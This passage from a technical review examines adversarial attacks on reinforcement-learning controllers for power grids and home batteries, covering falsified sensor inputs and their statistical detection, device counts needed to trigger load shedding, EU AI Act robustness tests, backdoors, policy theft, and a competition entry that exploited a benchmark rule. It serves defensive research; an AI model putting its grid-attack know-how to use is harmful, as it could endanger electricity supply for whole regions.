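| 20-level PPO, combined | 0.96 | 1.14 | 26.1% |

The two agents performed almost equally well without an attack. Under the combined attack, the SAC agent nearly always charged when it should have discharged, or the reverse, and the house's daily peaks almost doubled. The 20-level agent lost about two-thirds of its saving.

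### What the statistical checks caught

Few studies of attacks on RL controllers test whether anyone would notice the false readings. Broda-Milian and colleagues used a test called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets of observations:

$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ come from one set, and $y$ and $y'$ from the other. The function $k$ is close to 1 for similar observations and close to 0 for very different ones. If both sets follow the same pattern, observations are as similar between the sets as within them, so the result is near zero.

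The test also reacts to harmless differences. When the team split a year of genuine data by month, by week, or into odd and even hours, the test detected two different distributions. They got a usable baseline only by randomly dividing each day's 24 hours into two halves, 100 times over.

They then weakened the combined attack until it looked plausible. They kept most errors within 3% of a reading's range, left the time and solar output unaltered, and ruled out impossible values such as negative sunshine. The weakened attack still raised the SAC agent's consumption by nearly 10%, and its MMD was lower than any in the baseline.

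That result is weaker evidence of stealth than it sounds. Each false observation is a near copy of a genuine one, whereas the baseline compares different hours, so the false set should look unusually similar to the genuine set. But the team point out that a real defender has no genuine copy to compare against and must rely on past data, which drift as the weather and people's habits change.

A second check looked at how much each reading changed from one hour to the next. The attack calculates its errors afresh every hour, so they don't vary smoothly as real weather does. A simple limit would have missed 97.6% of the changes because they were within the normal range. But the MMD test on the whole year's changes gave a 0% probability that they came from the same distribution as the genuine ones.

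So a defender with a year of data could detect this attack. A load-altering attack might need false readings for only an hour, and the study does not show whether any test could detect so few readings without constant false alarms.

### Why some agents held up better

Under the weakened attack, the 20-level agent's consumption score rose by 0.025, compared with 0.085 for the SAC agent. To test whether the training method or the choice of actions explained the difference, the team trained another PPO agent that could choose any level. Its score rose by 0.104, which suggests that the fixed levels limited the 20-level agent's increase. The comparison is imperfect because the new agent needed 80 times as many training episodes and a different reward. The fixed levels did not help with ramping, which worsened slightly more for the 20-level agent than for the SAC agent.

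A likely explanation is that every small error shifts a continuous output, while an agent with fixed levels keeps the same action until another level ranks highest. Even then, the new action is usually the next level up or down, whereas in topology control it could be a completely different operation.

The team also tried adversarial training that alternates between training an adversary to falsify the readings and training the agent to cope. A learned adversary barely affected the resulting agent, and its performance fell less than the ordinary agent's under every attack. But it saved less electricity when there was no attack, and under untargeted attacks the house still used more than it did with the ordinary agent. Broda-Milian and colleagues don't recommend the method as a general defense against attackers who know the policy, though they think it could suit a large storage plant.

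In *The ART of CityLearn*, the thesis behind the paper, Broda-Milian (2024) found that this agent relied more on the time, which the adversary could not alter in training, and much less on the battery's charge and the house's load. An attacker who could change the controller's clock might undo much of the gain. Agents trained against larger errors learned never to use the battery, which makes them immune to the attack but useless as battery controllers.

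An attacker without the policy can record the agent's readings and actions, train a network to imitate the agent, and use the imitation to calculate errors to add to the readings. The attacker doesn't need to query the agent, and anyone able to alter the readings could probably see the necessary data. The attack needed errors of about 13% to wipe out the 20-level agent's saving and about 6% to wipe out the SAC agent's. Random errors of up to 20% had no significant effect. However, the team could detect attacks with errors above 3%, so this attack is the easiest to detect, although it requires the least from the attacker.

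### How many devices it takes

CityLearn doesn't model the wider grid, so none of these results shows a blackout. Maksud and Lakshminarayana (2025) simulated Great Britain's grid in *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids*, using the national operator's 36-zone model with about 40 gigawatts of demand. They suddenly added load in the zone near London. The table gives the smallest addition that pushed the frequency down to each limit, with and without 500 megawatts of batteries that respond automatically.

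| Frequency falls to | No batteries | 500 MW of batteries |
|---|---|---|
| 49.8 Hz, edge of normal operation | 660 MW | 881 MW |
| 49.5 Hz, legal limit | 900 MW | 1,174 MW |
| 48.8 Hz, automatic load shedding | 1,027 MW | 1,541 MW |

The figures in the last row equal 2.6% and 3.9% of demand. Timing mattered a lot. When the attack added 881 megawatts in three steps over five seconds, the frequency stayed above 49.8 hertz. When it added 1,541 megawatts in the same three steps, load shedding began after 85 seconds rather than 28. Maksud and Lakshminarayana suggest building response delays into smart devices, which would cost their owners very little.

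The real grid may be sturdier than the model. According to Help Net Security's *A battery storage cyberattack would look exactly like a badly tuned controller*, the operator runs the British system so that it can suddenly lose 1,320 megawatts and stay within its legal limits, but the modelled system went outside those limits at 900 to 1,174 megawatts. The model also assumes the same inertia for every conventional generator, and inertia in Britain is falling, which makes the real grid less sturdy.

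A rough count of devices follows from

$$N=\frac{\Delta P}{q\,p},$$

where $\Delta P$ is the power needed, $p$ the swing per device and $q$ the share of devices that respond. A home battery rated at 5 kilowatts adds 10 kilowatts of demand when it goes from full discharge to full charge. Reaching 1,541 megawatts takes about 154,000 of them if all respond. At the reversal rates in the CityLearn study, the attacker would have to mislead about 161,000 SAC agents or 590,000 agents with fixed levels, even if every reversal were a full swing at the same moment.

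Breaking into that many homes one at a time is hardly practical. But 17 of the agent's 31 inputs describe the weather, and many controllers could get their weather data from the same online service, so one false forecast might reach all of them. The CityLearn paper gives no result for an attack on shared inputs alone. Testing that would be more useful than repeating an attack on every reading in one house.

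### The disputed estimates for battery fleets

In September 2026, Centrii, a London security firm, published much lower estimates. It estimated that an attacker would need 1,500 storage units to destabilise the Texas grid and 400 for Great Britain's, but only 11 to 21 units of 2 megawatts each for a regional grid. Help Net Security points out that the Texas figure is about 100 times the regional one and that Centrii doesn't reconcile them.

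The Texas units average about 1 megawatt each, so 1,500 of them make 1.5 gigawatts. Britain has roughly 1,400 units totaling 6.8 gigawatts, so 400 make about 1.9 gigawatts, which is above the load-shedding threshold in the British simulation and at least the right order of magnitude. Hijacked batteries would also be unavailable to steady the frequency. The regional figure comes to just 22 to 42 megawatts.

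Centrii extrapolated the regional figure from *From Balance to Breach* (Öhrström, Oscarsson and colleagues, 2025), which the article credits to "Afzal and colleagues". The article says 15% of a battery fleet's power could push frequency out of its normal range. The paper's experiment used one simulated 2-megawatt battery, under conventional control, in a model city using about 210 megawatts. Random changes in demand had already pushed the frequency out of its normal range. The attacker then changed consumption by 15% of the battery's power, or 0.3 megawatts, in step with the battery's own corrections, and the frequency swung back and forth outside that range.

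The simulator calculates frequency as

$$f=50\times\frac{\text{production}}{\text{consumption}},$$

with no inertia, as Öhrström and colleagues acknowledge. By this formula, an extra 660 megawatts on a 40-gigawatt grid would lower the frequency by about 0.8 hertz, four times the fall in the British simulation. A real city also shares its frequency with the much larger grid around it, where 0.3 megawatts would disappear. The experiment does show that a small load can do more harm when it moves in step with a controller's corrections, but it can't support a count of batteries for a real region.

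Centrii's forecast of a 92.1% chance of a major attack by 2031 deserves even less weight. It comes from 10,000 simulation runs with assumed rates of compromise, and no such attack has happened.

### One account instead of many policies

Rafael Narezzi, Centrii's chief executive, told Help Net Security that a small number of trading companies and manufacturers dispatch batteries through cloud platforms, some controlling hundreds of megawatts across sites with different owners. An intruder with such a company's login could order the batteries to charge at once, and the platform would coordinate the timing. This attack requires no gradients, false readings or knowledge of any policy, and it would work equally well on batteries with no learned controller.

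Control-room operators would find the result hard to recognise, whether the attacker uses a stolen login or false readings, because frequency markets already pay batteries to switch from full charge to full discharge in under a second. Narezzi suggests looking for batteries at several sites that worsen a disturbance when they should be damping it, and that share only a dispatch platform.

The number of companies an attacker must break into may therefore matter more than the number of batteries. The UK government's *Large load controllers*, a policy paper updated in March 2026, sets out a plan to regulate the cyber security of firms that control 300 megawatts or more of smart appliances and batteries. Four firms of that size would together control more than the 1,027 megawatts that triggered load shedding in the British simulation without batteries.

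## Testing a control-room assistant against European robustness requirements

The EU's AI Act requires some AI systems to withstand faults and attacks, but it includes no test for this. In 2025 Tjhay and colleagues proposed one for an RL assistant that recommends line-switching actions to a control-room operator. They falsified the assistant's inputs without changing the simulated grid and measured how much worse the results became.

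### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 applies only to AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Such a system must have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout its life. It must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which its developer can achieve partly through backup systems or fail-safe plans. If the system keeps learning in service, the developer must limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into its training. Article 15 also lists types of deliberate attack that developers must guard against where appropriate. The tests by Tjhay and colleagues cover only some of these requirements.

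| Article 15 requires protection against | Test |
|---|---|
| Errors and faults | Random measurement faults |
| Inputs designed to cause a mistake | Gradient-estimated changes, RL attacker |
| Poisoned training data | None |
| Tampered pre-trained components | None |
| Attacks on confidentiality | None |

An assistant with a backdoor could therefore do well in every test.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, left the wording of Article 15 unchanged but added an easier way to meet its cybersecurity requirement. High-risk systems that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, count as meeting that requirement if they satisfy certain conditions in that law. Their developers still have to show accuracy and robustness separately.

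### Whether a switching assistant is high-risk

The Act lists AI used in electricity supply as high-risk only if it serves as a "safety component". Under the July amendments, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that only helps users or optimises performance, without affecting safety, does not qualify.

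A switching assistant probably counts as a safety component, because the new definition includes the consequences of failure and bad advice could start a cascade. Relieving an overload also protects the line and may stop a cascade. A vendor could call the assistant an optimisation tool because it lowers operating costs, but that description wouldn't determine its classification.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) make this less certain. They limit the category to AI that directly protects the physical integrity of infrastructure, which McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's commentary, calls a "narrow gateway". Two of the Commission's examples come close to the switching assistant:

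- AI that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions, such as grid stability or shutdown procedures, is high-risk.
- AI that warns the control room of a coming outage, so that operators can switch loads in time, is not. The Commission reasons that it only gives operators more options and that a false warning causes no outage.

The assistant supports decisions about a critical function, as in the first example, and acts only through an operator, as in the second. However, unlike a false warning, a false recommendation can overload a line if the operator follows it.

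The draft also states that human involvement doesn't affect whether a listed use is high-risk, so a provider cannot avoid the category just by requiring it. This is hard to reconcile with the warning example, where the Commission's reasoning depends on the operator making the final decision. The draft also takes backup protection into account. A vendor could cite the relays that disconnect an overloaded line, but these relays protect only that line and don't prevent a cascade.

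The Commission would also limit the category to systems used by companies that a member state has formally identified as critical. A national transmission operator is an obvious candidate, but the owner of a small microgrid probably isn't. AI that serves only cybersecurity is also outside the category, so a program that only checked for falsified inputs would not be high-risk even if the assistant it protected were.

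The draft guidelines date from May 2026, two months before the EU changed the definition they interpret, so the final version may differ. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the European Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year. The Commission notes that they will not be binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. For now, a developer selling such an assistant to a national grid operator would be wise to assume that Article 15 applies.

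The developer has time to prepare because the amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules for electricity supply to 2 December 2027 (Bayern Innovativ, *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure*).

### Three programs that falsify the inputs

Tjhay's team used three perturbation agents.

The first introduces random errors to imitate faulty measuring equipment. It doesn't select the most harmful errors, so it doesn't represent an attacker.

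The second estimates gradients from outside and changes readings by up to 10% in harmful directions. (The claim that state estimation can't detect errors of this size is doubtful, for the reasons given earlier.)

The third agent is itself trained with RL. It learns when and how to interfere, so it can leave the assistant's inputs unchanged for hours and falsify them just as a line approaches its limit. It can also replace readings with zeros or very large values, which the gradient agent cannot do because of its 10% limit.

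A real attacker would need a copy of the assistant to develop either of the last two attacks. The assistant's developer already has one, so this requirement doesn't prevent the developer from using them as tests.

### Lost reward, changed actions and recovery

The simplest measure is lost reward, which compares the assistant's total reward with false inputs to its total with true ones. Tjhay and colleagues also count the steps before the grid fails, and how often the false inputs change the recommended action. With $o_t$ for the true observation and $\tilde{o}_t$ for the false one, the number of changed actions per 1,000 steps is

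$$C=\frac{1000}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\big[\pi(\tilde{o}_t)\neq\pi(o_t)\big],$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and the bracket counts 1 whenever the two actions differ.

A fourth measure, reward per action, helps explain why an assistant lost reward. Suppose an assistant normally earns 1,000 points in 1,000 steps, counting a decision to do nothing as an action. Under one attack, it survives the whole run but earns only 600 points because its choices are worse. Under another, it earns one point per step until the grid fails at step 600. Both attacks reduce the total reward by 40%, but the reward per action is 0.6 in the first case and 1.0 in the second. Because the second case scores higher despite ending in a blackout, reward per action should be read together with survival time.

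The fifth measure is recovery time, the number of steps the assistant needs to return to normal performance after a disturbance. It measures resilience, or how well the assistant recovers, which Tjhay and colleagues distinguish from robustness, or how much performance it keeps while something is wrong. An assistant can be robust to small errors and still recover badly from a large one, for example if a single wrong switching action leaves the grid in an arrangement that takes hours to undo.

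### Results on the 14-bus grid

The team ran 35 episodes on a 14-bus test grid. In most tests with random faults or gradient-estimated changes, reward and survival stayed above 90%. When the RL agent made the changes, all three of the study's main measures fell below 30%.

The gradient agent changed 1.7 actions per 1,000 steps and the RL agent changed 53.4. If each step lasts the usual five minutes, 1,000 steps take about three and a half days, so the gradient agent changed an action about once every two days and the RL agent about once every hour and a half.

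Even the RL agent left about 95% of the assistant's actions unchanged. The few it changed did a great deal of harm, because a single wrong or missed switching action on a transmission grid can end the run. In the house-battery experiment, by contrast, many changed actions did little harm.

The number of changed actions also depends on how often the assistant needs to act. If the assistant would have acted in only 20 of 1,000 steps, and the gradient agent's 1.7 changes all fell within those 20, the agent would have altered more than 8% of the assistant's interventions. Reporting changed actions separately for calm and stressed periods would remove this ambiguity.

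The gradient agent may have done so little because the assistant is robust to errors of 10%, or because the attack was poor at finding the harmful ones. An attacker who sees only the chosen action will struggle to estimate a gradient for a policy with a fixed list of actions, because a small change to the input usually leaves the choice unchanged. The estimated gradient is then zero and doesn't show which way to change the input. Chen, Arnold and colleagues did much more damage to a different topology agent with errors of only 5%, though that agent performed poorly even without an attack. A high score against the gradient agent would be stronger evidence of robustness if a more powerful attack with the same 10% limit also failed.

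### Better timing or bigger errors?

Unlike the gradient agent, the RL agent could choose when to attack and could insert values far outside the 10% limit. The comparison can't show which difference caused the collapse, and the two call for different responses. If timing was responsible, a utility would struggle to detect small errors at rare moments. Ordinary data checks might remove much of the danger if the cause was zeros and huge values.

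In the earlier example, two meters should both read 100 megawatts with a typical error of 1. If an attacker sets one to zero, the best estimate becomes 50, and the test adds $50^2+50^2=5{,}000$, compared with a cutoff of about 6.6. Bad-data detection would easily reject that. A simple range check would catch a very large value, but it would miss the zero unless it also checked whether the line's breakers were open, because zero is the correct reading for a disconnected line.

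Zeros are still worth testing because dead sensors and broken links can produce them without an attacker, and Article 15 covers faults as well as attacks. The test shows what could happen if zeros reached the assistant, so it is relevant to a utility that feeds the assistant raw measurements. The result probably overstates the risk for a utility that checks its data first.

Repeating the experiment with the RL agent limited to 10% would distinguish between the two explanations. A second repeat could keep the large errors but pass the data through state estimation before it reaches the assistant. If reward and survival stayed low in both, the case that the assistant itself is fragile would be much stronger.

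### The missing operator

The assistant only gives advice, but in the test its recommendations take effect without an operator to reject bad ones. The results therefore describe the policy acting alone, and an operator using the assistant could do better or worse.

Marot and colleagues describe a hard scenario from the 2020 competition in which an RL agent was the only one to survive a strong attack on a very high-voltage line. The agent then failed after another attack, which they judged a human could most probably have handled. They concluded that such an agent is better seen as an assistant than as a fully autonomous controller.

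But they also found that people struggle to study combinations of more than three actions, and considered some of the agent's sequences superhuman. An operator who can't follow the plan has to either trust it or judge it by its first step. If the operator's screen shows the same false readings that misled the assistant, the bad advice may look sensible. An experiment could measure this by giving operators a mix of sound and corrupted recommendations and counting how many of each they accept.

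### What AI4REALNET has done since

The paper came out of AI4REALNET, an EU research project on AI for electricity, railways and air traffic control. According to the project catalogue AIODP, AI4REALNET runs from October 2023 to March 2027 and covers both AI that helps human controllers and AI that acts autonomously.

The project has since extended the approach. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, an official summary of its work up to September 2025, describes an evaluation framework with 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios. Each of the three fields has its own perturbation agents to simulate cyberattacks and failures. The framework keeps recovery as a measure of resilience, which the summary presents as complementing the AI Act's concept of robustness. It also has protocols for measuring operators' workload and trust, which could help with the missing-operator problem. The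 summary contains no scores, so it doesn't show whether a newer assistant would have withstood the RL agent.

Slides from February (AI4REALNET, 2026) show how the project's power-grid components fit together. Grid2Op simulates the grid, InteractiveAI provides the operator's screen, and the assistant can use several kinds of RL agent, including "safe RL". The slides also show an alarm function. The project's publication list on CORDIS includes a user-experience study of a congestion-management tool, so the researchers are studying operators as well as policies.

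The project also gave its name to a 2026 L2RPN competition on a 118-bus grid, in which the opponent cut lines but did not falsify measurements. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry with no learned decision rule. The controller uses grid equations to find promising actions, simulates each one ten minutes ahead, and picks the one with the lowest cost. It completed 189 of the 208 final scenarios and ranked among the top five entries.

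Part of the controller's method exploited the competition's rules. The opponent had a list of lines it could attack in each region. Its attacks were scheduled about 32 hours apart and lasted two hours on average. If any line on a region's list was already out of service, the opponent cancelled its attack there. The controller therefore kept one carefully chosen line disconnected in each region when the grid was calm enough, which prevented some attacks.

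Krame Kadurha and colleagues acknowledge that this works only because of that rule. A real attacker would have no reason to stop because a line was already open, and a grid with lines missing has less spare capacity for the next failure. Someone who saw only how many scenarios were completed could easily mistake the trick for robustness. The same could happen with any fixed test that developers know in advance, including one for Article 15. An assessor would need to look at how an assistant passed, or change the attacks between tests.

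The controller would nevertheless make a good comparison for Tjhay's test. It starts its simulations from the observed state of the grid, so false readings could mislead it even though it learned nothing. If zeros and huge values ruined its performance too, the collapse below 30% would be little evidence of a weakness specific to RL. If it still performed well, that would be evidence that the learned policy adds a weakness.

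### Nobody has set a pass mark

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, and Tjhay and colleagues measure robustness but do not say how much is enough. If an assistant keeps 90% of its reward, the missing tenth could come from slightly higher losses on every run or from a blackout on one run in ten. A pass mark based on reward alone would treat these as equal.

Harmonised European standards could settle such questions, because a system that follows the relevant ones is presumed to meet the Act's requirements. These standards are late, and the European Union gives the delay as one reason for amending the Act. The amended text requires the Commission to request the necessary standards "without undue delay", but it sets no threshold for grid controllers.

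An international standard already covers one way of checking a neural network. ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, deals with formal methods, which use mathematical proof to establish how a network behaves for every input in a chosen range. Tests like Tjhay's can only sample that range. For a switching assistant, one could try to prove that

$$\pi(o+\delta)=\pi(o)\quad\text{for every }\delta\text{ with }\|\delta\|\le\epsilon .$$

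The one-line controller from the earlier section, which switches when the reading exceeds 0.95, illustrates such a proof. If readings can be wrong by up to 10%, a true loading $\rho$ may appear as low as $0.9\rho$. The controller is therefore certain to switch only when $0.9\rho>0.95$, at a true loading above about 1.06, when the line is already overloaded. Lowering the threshold to 0.90 would guarantee a switch as soon as the line exceeds its limit, but a reading 10% too high could then trigger an unnecessary switch at a true loading of only 0.82. The proof makes this trade-off explicit, but someone still has to choose the error size and decide whether switching too late is worse than switching unnecessarily.

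A pass mark based on sampling would need far more than 35 episodes. An assistant that survived all 35 could still have a true failure rate of about 8%, because at that rate it would have roughly a 5% chance of completing them without a failure. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of episodes end in failure would take about 300 episodes without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to the attacks in the test, and an RL attacker trained against the finished assistant might find another.

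## What reviews of published attacks found

Five reviews published since 2023 help with choosing attacks for a robustness test by showing which ones researchers have already tried and on what systems, though none focuses on experiments with grid RL controllers. Zhang's *Reinforcement Learning-Based Approaches for Enhancing Security and Resilience in Smart Control* (2024) is the closest in subject, because it surveys RL in smart grids and smart homes. But of the nine attack methods in its table, five come from Atari games and four from path planning, with none from grids or homes.

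The newest review, *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT* (Alsaidlani, Rashid and Aljabri, 2026), covers machine learning in all kinds of networked industrial equipment. It started with a search of five publishers' databases, while the other reviewers mostly relied on their own knowledge of the field.

| Review | Question | Papers and selection |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2023 | How can attackers mislead machine learning in grids, and what helps against them? | 31 attack entries, five of them on RL; authors' own collection |
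| Zhang, 2024 | What attacks and defences exist for RL in smart grids and homes? | Nine attack methods; author's own choice |
| Agah and colleagues, 2024 | Do researchers neglect poisoning in power grids? | 17 grid papers; authors' own choice |
| *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, October 2025 | What attacks and defences exist for deep RL in general? | "Representative" work from 2021 to 2025 |
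| Alsaidlani and colleagues, August 2026 | How realistic are attacks on industrial machine learning, and what do defences cost? | 50 studies, mostly from 5,198 search results |

Only the last review describes a search that someone else could repeat. Alsaidlani and colleagues screened 5,198 results by title and abstract, which left 157. They ended with 50 after applying their criteria and adding two studies from a second search. They excluded preprints without peer review and kept only one study when several covered the same topic. Their search required a term such as "industrial IoT" or "ICS" (industrial control systems), so it could miss papers that mention only power grids. That may be why just one of their 28 attack studies seems to target an RL controller. Two others in their "RL-based" category use RL as the attacker's tool.

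Agah and colleagues concluded that poisoning gets much less attention than false inputs, but they cite eight grid papers on poisoning and nine on false inputs, so their selection hardly shows a gap. The 2026 review supports the conclusion better, since three of its 28 studies are on poisoning.

### Which threats have evidence behind them

The table combines the reviews with the grid experiments already described, ordered roughly from the strongest evidence for grid RL to the weakest. It omits line cuts, which change the grid itself.

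| Threat | Grid RL | Other grid machine learning | RL outside grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| False observations | Many simulations: voltage, topology, load shedding, microgrids, home batteries | Many: forecasts, stability checks, state estimation | Many: games, robots, driving |
| Attacks between agents | One demand-response simulation | Poisoned updates in shared load forecasting | Several, on teams of agents |
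| Altered actions | Microgrid simulations, but the change would disturb any controller | Little, since most of these models issue no commands | Some, but fewer than for observations |
| Reward and data poisoning | One energy-pricing simulation; one microgrid study with an unclear set-up | Several: load forecasts, event classification, theft detection | Several, including changes to how the training environment behaves |
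| Model theft | One imitation of a home battery's policy | Two substitute models | Imitated policies and inferred rewards |
| Backdoors | One microgrid study that may not have altered the policy | None in these reviews | Several, including one on a physical robot |

False observations are the only threat that several teams have tested independently on grid RL controllers. Every entry in the grid RL column comes from simulation.

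Two of the reviews cover the demand-response experiment. Zeng, Qiu and Sun (2022) trained a group of building controllers to flatten their district's demand together, then made one of them the attacker. It learned to falsify its own state so that the others, which relied on that information to coordinate, made bad decisions. Hour-to-hour swings in demand grew by 41%. As a defence, the team trained an attacker, trained the group against it, and repeated the cycle with different agents as the attacker. Zhang and colleagues object that this attacker knows every parameter of the controllers, the system and the defence. That is a fair criticism of the size of the effect, but the attacker's access is more plausible, because a customer who joins such a scheme already owns one of the devices and doesn't need to break into anyone else's.

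Backdoor attacks on teams of agents have been shown only outside power-grid control. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes MARNet, an attack that combines a trigger in the environment with poisoned actions and rewards during training. The team behaves normally until the trigger appears, and then the few agents that can see it take their worst action. A microgrid with one agent per source has a similar structure, but its agents may share much less information than a team in a game, and these reviews report no attempt to attack one this way.

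The same survey describes poisoning that changes how the training environment responds to actions but leaves the reward unchanged. The attacker incurs a penalty for each departure from the environment's true behaviour, which keeps the changes small. The earlier example of a false thermal limit in a grid simulator would be an attack of this kind.

### Stealing a policy by watching it

Model theft, also called model extraction, means reconstructing a policy from what it does. For a simple controller this takes very little. If the output is a weighted sum of three readings plus a constant,

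$$a=w_1o_1+w_2o_2+w_3o_3+b,$$

there are four unknowns, and four suitably different observations with their outputs are enough to solve for all of them. A neural network has far too many parameters for this, so the thief trains a copy $\hat\pi$ to give the same outputs:

$$\min_{\hat\pi}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(\hat\pi(o_i),\,\pi(o_i)\big),$$

where $\ell$ penalises each mismatch and $N$ is the number of recorded decisions.

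Zhang and colleagues describe two substitute models built to attack grid software other than RL. For the first, the attackers queried a program that infers which appliances are running in a home and trained a substitute on its answers. They then made the original program misclassify more than 40% of the active appliances. For the second, the attackers trained a substitute without querying the target. They monitored a few voltages and currents, grouped the events they saw, and used the groups as training data. The grid RL example in the table is the imitated house-battery policy.

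An attacker can also try to steal a controller's reward function. Alsaidlani and colleagues include an attack that used inverse RL on a simulated industrial controller. Inverse RL infers the likely reward function from a controller's behaviour. The attacker needs some prior knowledge of how the reward is structured, but learns which outcomes it most strongly favours or penalises.

The rate at which a copied policy agrees with the original can be misleading. If a topology agent does nothing in 95% of steps, a copy that never acts will agree with it 95% of the time but be useless for planning an attack. The attacker needs examples of the agent's decisions during stressed periods, which are rare on a well-run grid. A home battery controller sets an action every hour, so its policy should be much easier to copy from recordings.

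Zhang and colleagues leave model theft in grids mostly to future research. They warn that utilities may outsource training to public cloud platforms, where outsiders can query a model even when its parameters stay secret. One protection they describe lets a forecasting model work on encrypted data, but it required approximations that pushed the average forecast error above 10%.

### Attackers who know too much

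Half the attack studies in the 2026 review consider only an attacker with full access to the model. The first four counts below are calculated from the review's percentages.

| Finding in the 2026 review | Studies |
|---|---|
| White-box only | 14 of 28 |
| Black-box only | 6 of 28 |
| Partial knowledge only (gray-box) | 5 of 28 |
| More than one level of knowledge | 3 of 28 |
| Concrete measurement of physical timing | 1 of 50 |
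| Benchmark on a specific class of small industrial device | 0 of 50 |
| Same method tested consistently across several industries | 0 of 50 |

Published studies also tend to assume that the attacker knows a lot about the grid. Zhang and colleagues list 11 studies in which the attacker knows everything about the power system and the model's inputs, and only four that limit the attacker.

Alsaidlani and colleagues call white-box results a theoretical upper bound on vulnerability. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, but a gradient attack finds only some of the harmful inputs, so a better method with the same access might cause more damage.

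Two grid studies in these reviews compare attacks made with access to the model (white-box) and without it (black-box), though neither attacked a controller. In the first, a program that judges whether voltage will recover after a fault fell from over 95% accuracy to below 10% under a white-box attack and below 20% under a black-box one, so keeping the model secret hardly helped. Secrecy helped more in the second study. A white-box attack cut the accuracy of a stability check for a simulated 68-bus grid from 98% to 38%, but the same false inputs left three other models at between 65% and 85%. The second attack had to obey physical constraints, while Zhang and colleagues criticise the first for largely ignoring them. Constraints may leave fewer errors that work on several models at once, although the models and data also differed.

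The 2026 review suggests that a realistic attacker of an RL controller needs only to interact with the system and observe its feedback. One attack in the review learned this way and, after about 600 training episodes of falsified sensor readings, reduced an intrusion detector's success rate from 100% to zero. That many attempts on a working substation would be easy to notice, so an attacker would have to practise on a copy or a simulator.

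### Physical limits, hardware and the cost of defence

False data on a grid must respect physical limits to go unnoticed, so operators can use those limits to detect attacks. The 2026 review found that most of the gradient-based and generated attacks it covered lack a check that their false data stay within these limits. In one study of security assessment that Zhang and colleagues describe, protecting a few vulnerable measurements made the model much more robust, though the result may not hold on other grids.

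Hardware experiments suggest how much realistic constraints matter. Alsaidlani and colleagues describe a test bed in which a real Siemens controller runs a simulated water-tank process. The attackers had to get past an intrusion detector while keeping their network packets valid and the harmful content intact. One method succeeded for 100% of reconnaissance packets, 81% of packets that misused the controller's function codes, and only 21% of those that injected false data or commands. In the one study with physical timing, an attacker drove a motor between 100 and 280 revolutions per minute, with updates about every 0.09 seconds. Both studies show that attacks on industrial machine learning can have physical effects, but they targeted detectors and so provide little evidence about RL.

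The 2026 review found that the defences with the best reported results tend to be the hardest to run on small devices:

| Defence | Reported benefit | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Roughly 4–15% better under attack | Expensive to train, cheap to run; weaker against unfamiliar attacks |
| Detecting false inputs | Often above 99% accuracy | Often heavy computing; one detector's score fell from 98% to 44% under a new attack |
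| Monitoring during operation | Few false alarms | One monitor took 20–21 seconds to give its predictions |
| Several defences together | Broadest protection | Most complex; one added 29% to training time |

The right defense for a grid depends on the controller's speed. A 20-second check could fit into the five-minute steps of topology control, but emergency load shedding would be over before the check finished. Adversarial training suits fast controllers better because most of the computing is done beforehand, but Zhang and colleagues warn that it can reduce accuracy on genuine data and that developers may have to repeat it often. Demand and weather change with the seasons, so readings that look like an attack in April could be normal in August.

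Computing time also limits conventional planning. Agah and colleagues describe a method that schedules generation to withstand up to three simultaneous equipment failures. It produced a quarter to a third as many violations of grid limits as an ordinary schedule. The method took about 21 minutes on a laptop, which is fast enough to plan the next day's generation but too slow to respond to an overload in progress.

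### What a count of papers leaves out

None of the 31 entries in the table by Zhang and colleagues records a failed attack. The reported effects range from 1.3% of operating points misclassified to the near-total failure of the voltage check. They are listed in a column headed "Attack Consequence", where an attack that had no effect would not naturally fit. Some researchers must have tried attacks that didn't work, but they have less reason to write up failures, and journals have less reason to accept them.

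If a share $p$ of attempted attacks succeed, and researchers publish a share $s$ of the successes and $f$ of the failures, the success rate in print is

$$\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f}.$$

In an invented example where 30% of attacks succeed, and 90% of successes but only 10% of failures are published, 79% of published attacks would be successes. A published success still proves that the tested model was vulnerable, but it doesn't show how likely a utility's own controller is to fail. Publication bias also affects research on defences, since a team that proposes one usually wants to show that it works.

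The papers are also not fully independent. Of the five RL cases that Zhang and colleagues list, three used L2RPN environments or data. If the simulator triggers blackouts too easily, all three could overstate the damage. Adding up the reviews' cases would make this worse by counting some experiments, such as the demand-response one, twice.

The results cannot simply be averaged, because the studies differ in data, models, error sizes, measures of success and attacker knowledge. Alsaidlani and colleagues decided against pooling them statistically in a meta-analysis for this reason. They also relied on each paper's claims without verifying them. Reviewers can introduce mistakes too. Zhang and colleagues write in their text that an attack on a neural-network state estimator raised its error more than 100-fold, but they give the increase as more than 10-fold in their table. They may have measured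 the error in two ways, but anyone who needs the figure should check the original paper.

How many studies fall in a category depends partly on how the reviewers define it. The 2026 review lists nine studies under gradient-based attacks and one under false data injection, although several of the nine also falsify sensor data. Convenience also affects the counts, because gradient attacks are simple to program and public simulators save a research team months of work. Many papers can therefore cover a method that no criminal ever uses, while a stolen password may do more harm but give researchers little to publish. Estimating how often RL controllers are attacked would require incident reports and a count of the controllers in service.

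## Where these controllers run and what real grid intrusions have reached

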